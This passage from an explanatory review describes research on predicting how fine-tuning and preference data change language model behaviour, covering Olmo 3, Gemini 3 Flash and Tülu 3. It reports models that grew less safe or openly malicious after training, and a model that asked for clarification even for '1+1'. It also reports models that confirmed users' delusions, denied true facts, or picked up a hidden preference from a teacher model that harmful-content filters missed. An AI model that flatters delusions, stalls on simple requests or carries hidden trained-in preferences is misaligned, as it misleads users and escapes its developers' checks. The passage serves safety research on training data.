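Screening a dataset for one trait can't show what else it might change. In 2026, researchers in MATS, a training programme for AI safety research, tried to predict changes across a whole ranking of values. They ranked 265 values in Olmo 3 at each stage of its training, using 43,960 requests that each put two values in conflict. The model became safer during supervised fine-tuning on instructions and less safe during preference training.

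They then used gradients, activations or text embeddings to measure how closely the training data matched each value, and compared the predicted order of changes with the real one. The predictions were usually better than chance, even when made from only 1 percent of the data. On a dataset of buggy code, predictions from activations correlated moderately with the real changes, but text embeddings failed because the text looked like ordinary programming.

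The researchers still call their results "somewhat inconclusive", with good reason. Many of the values rise or fall with the model's general readiness to refuse, so a method that detected only this change could appear to predict dozens of separate ones. The method also predicts the order of the changes but not their size, so developers could not have used it to foresee that some models would become openly malicious.

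One preference dataset meant to teach harmlessness paired safer answers with more harmful ones, so the method predicted a safer model. But even the preferred answers were less safe than those the model would have written itself, and training made the model less safe. A developer who compares only the two answers in each pair would make the same wrong prediction.

Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, had more success with the public preference data for Olmo 3. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's activations into features that people can often interpret, to find features more common in preferred responses than in rejected ones. They predicted that training would make these features more common in the model's answers, then trained Llama 3.1 8B to check. The predictions explained about 90 percent of the variation in how groups of features changed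 overall, but only 58 percent for particular kinds of request.

The tool also found preferred responses that comply with unsafe requests. The trained model did become less safe, which agrees with the MATS result for Olmo 3 itself. This is the best evidence that inspection can catch a problem before training. But Bhalla and colleagues measured the 90 percent on requests from the same dataset, so that figure doesn't show how well the method predicts behaviour in situations unlike the training data.

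### Patterns that no single example shows

A dataset can also teach a bad habit when every example in it is good. Google DeepMind trained Gemini 3 Flash on examples of asking for clarification when a request leaves out something important. The model then asked for clarification all the time, even when asked "What is 1+1?". If every request in a dataset is unclear, a model can fit the data just as well by always asking as by asking only when needed.

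To find such patterns before training, the team built a procedure with three steps:

1. **Scan.** A language model reads batches of examples and lists recurring patterns in their structure, rhetoric or behaviour.
2. **Cluster.** The team merges duplicates and keeps only the patterns that appeared in more than one scan.
3. **Count.** A language model checks a larger sample for each remaining pattern, using a loose and a strict definition.

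The procedure is better at finding patterns than at predicting their effects. The team noticed that many examples began by validating the user's feelings, and suspected that this made Gemini more willing to confirm a user's delusions. They removed those examples and retrained the model. The share of its answers that began this way fell from 26 to 20 percent, but it confirmed delusions about as often as before. In a separate run, they removed examples that began by directly agreeing or disagreeing with the user's premise, and the share of answers that began that way fell from 52 to 41 percent. Removing the clearest examples of each habit therefore left most of the habit in place.

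In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) found similar problems in Tülu 3, an earlier open model from the Allen Institute for AI. About 11,000 of its 940,000 fine-tuning examples teach it to challenge false premises. In about 250 of these, the question contains a false premise about an invention, such as that James Watt invented the airplane. The trained model also wrongly denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. Such denials became less common when the researchers trained models on fewer of the invention examples or added questions with true premises. Leaving out the rest of the 11,000 examples also helped, so the habit came partly from data that never mentioned inventions.

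Other patterns were even harder to spot. The word "elucidate" appears about 2,000 times in the data, 85 percent of them in one coding dataset, and Tülu 3 sometimes responded to formal language by writing code nobody had asked for. Another 220 examples teach the model that the Allen Institute made it, and it sometimes credited the institute with other companies' models. A reviewer could approve each of these examples, because the problem lies in which requests and responses occur together.

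Murray and colleagues built one tool to find such failures and another to trace them. The first combines features of requests, such as formal language, and keeps reusing the combinations that bring out a given failure. It also found unexpected behaviour in commercial models. For example, Claude Haiku 4.5 answered "Is 5+8=13?" by calling the sum incorrect and then giving 13 as the correct answer. The second tool starts from a failure, finds the training responses that most resemble it, and counts which features their requests share. This can show a developer what to fix, but only after training has produced the failure.

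### How far inspection can replace training and testing

Inspecting a dataset is more informative when it turns up a problem than when it finds none. Content filters flagged between 76 and 99 percent of the openly harmful datasets that Villegas-Suarez and colleagues used for comparison, so developers have good reason to run them. But the same filters passed nearly all the false-fact data, and no method described here can show that a dataset is harmless. Inspection works best for choosing between versions of the same dataset or checking a specific suspicion.

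Anything beyond that needs a trial run, which may not take much more computing time than a prediction. The prediction method by Wang, Xu and colleagues took between 10 and 27 percent of the computing time of the training it was meant to replace. The trial has to resemble the final training, and the tests need to include the system prompts and formats used in that training. A run that trains only a small adapter could greatly exaggerate a hidden preference that full training would barely transfer, as happened with the cat-loving teacher (87 percent with an adapter, 3 percent with full training). A run on a small sample could miss a preference that appears only with more data.
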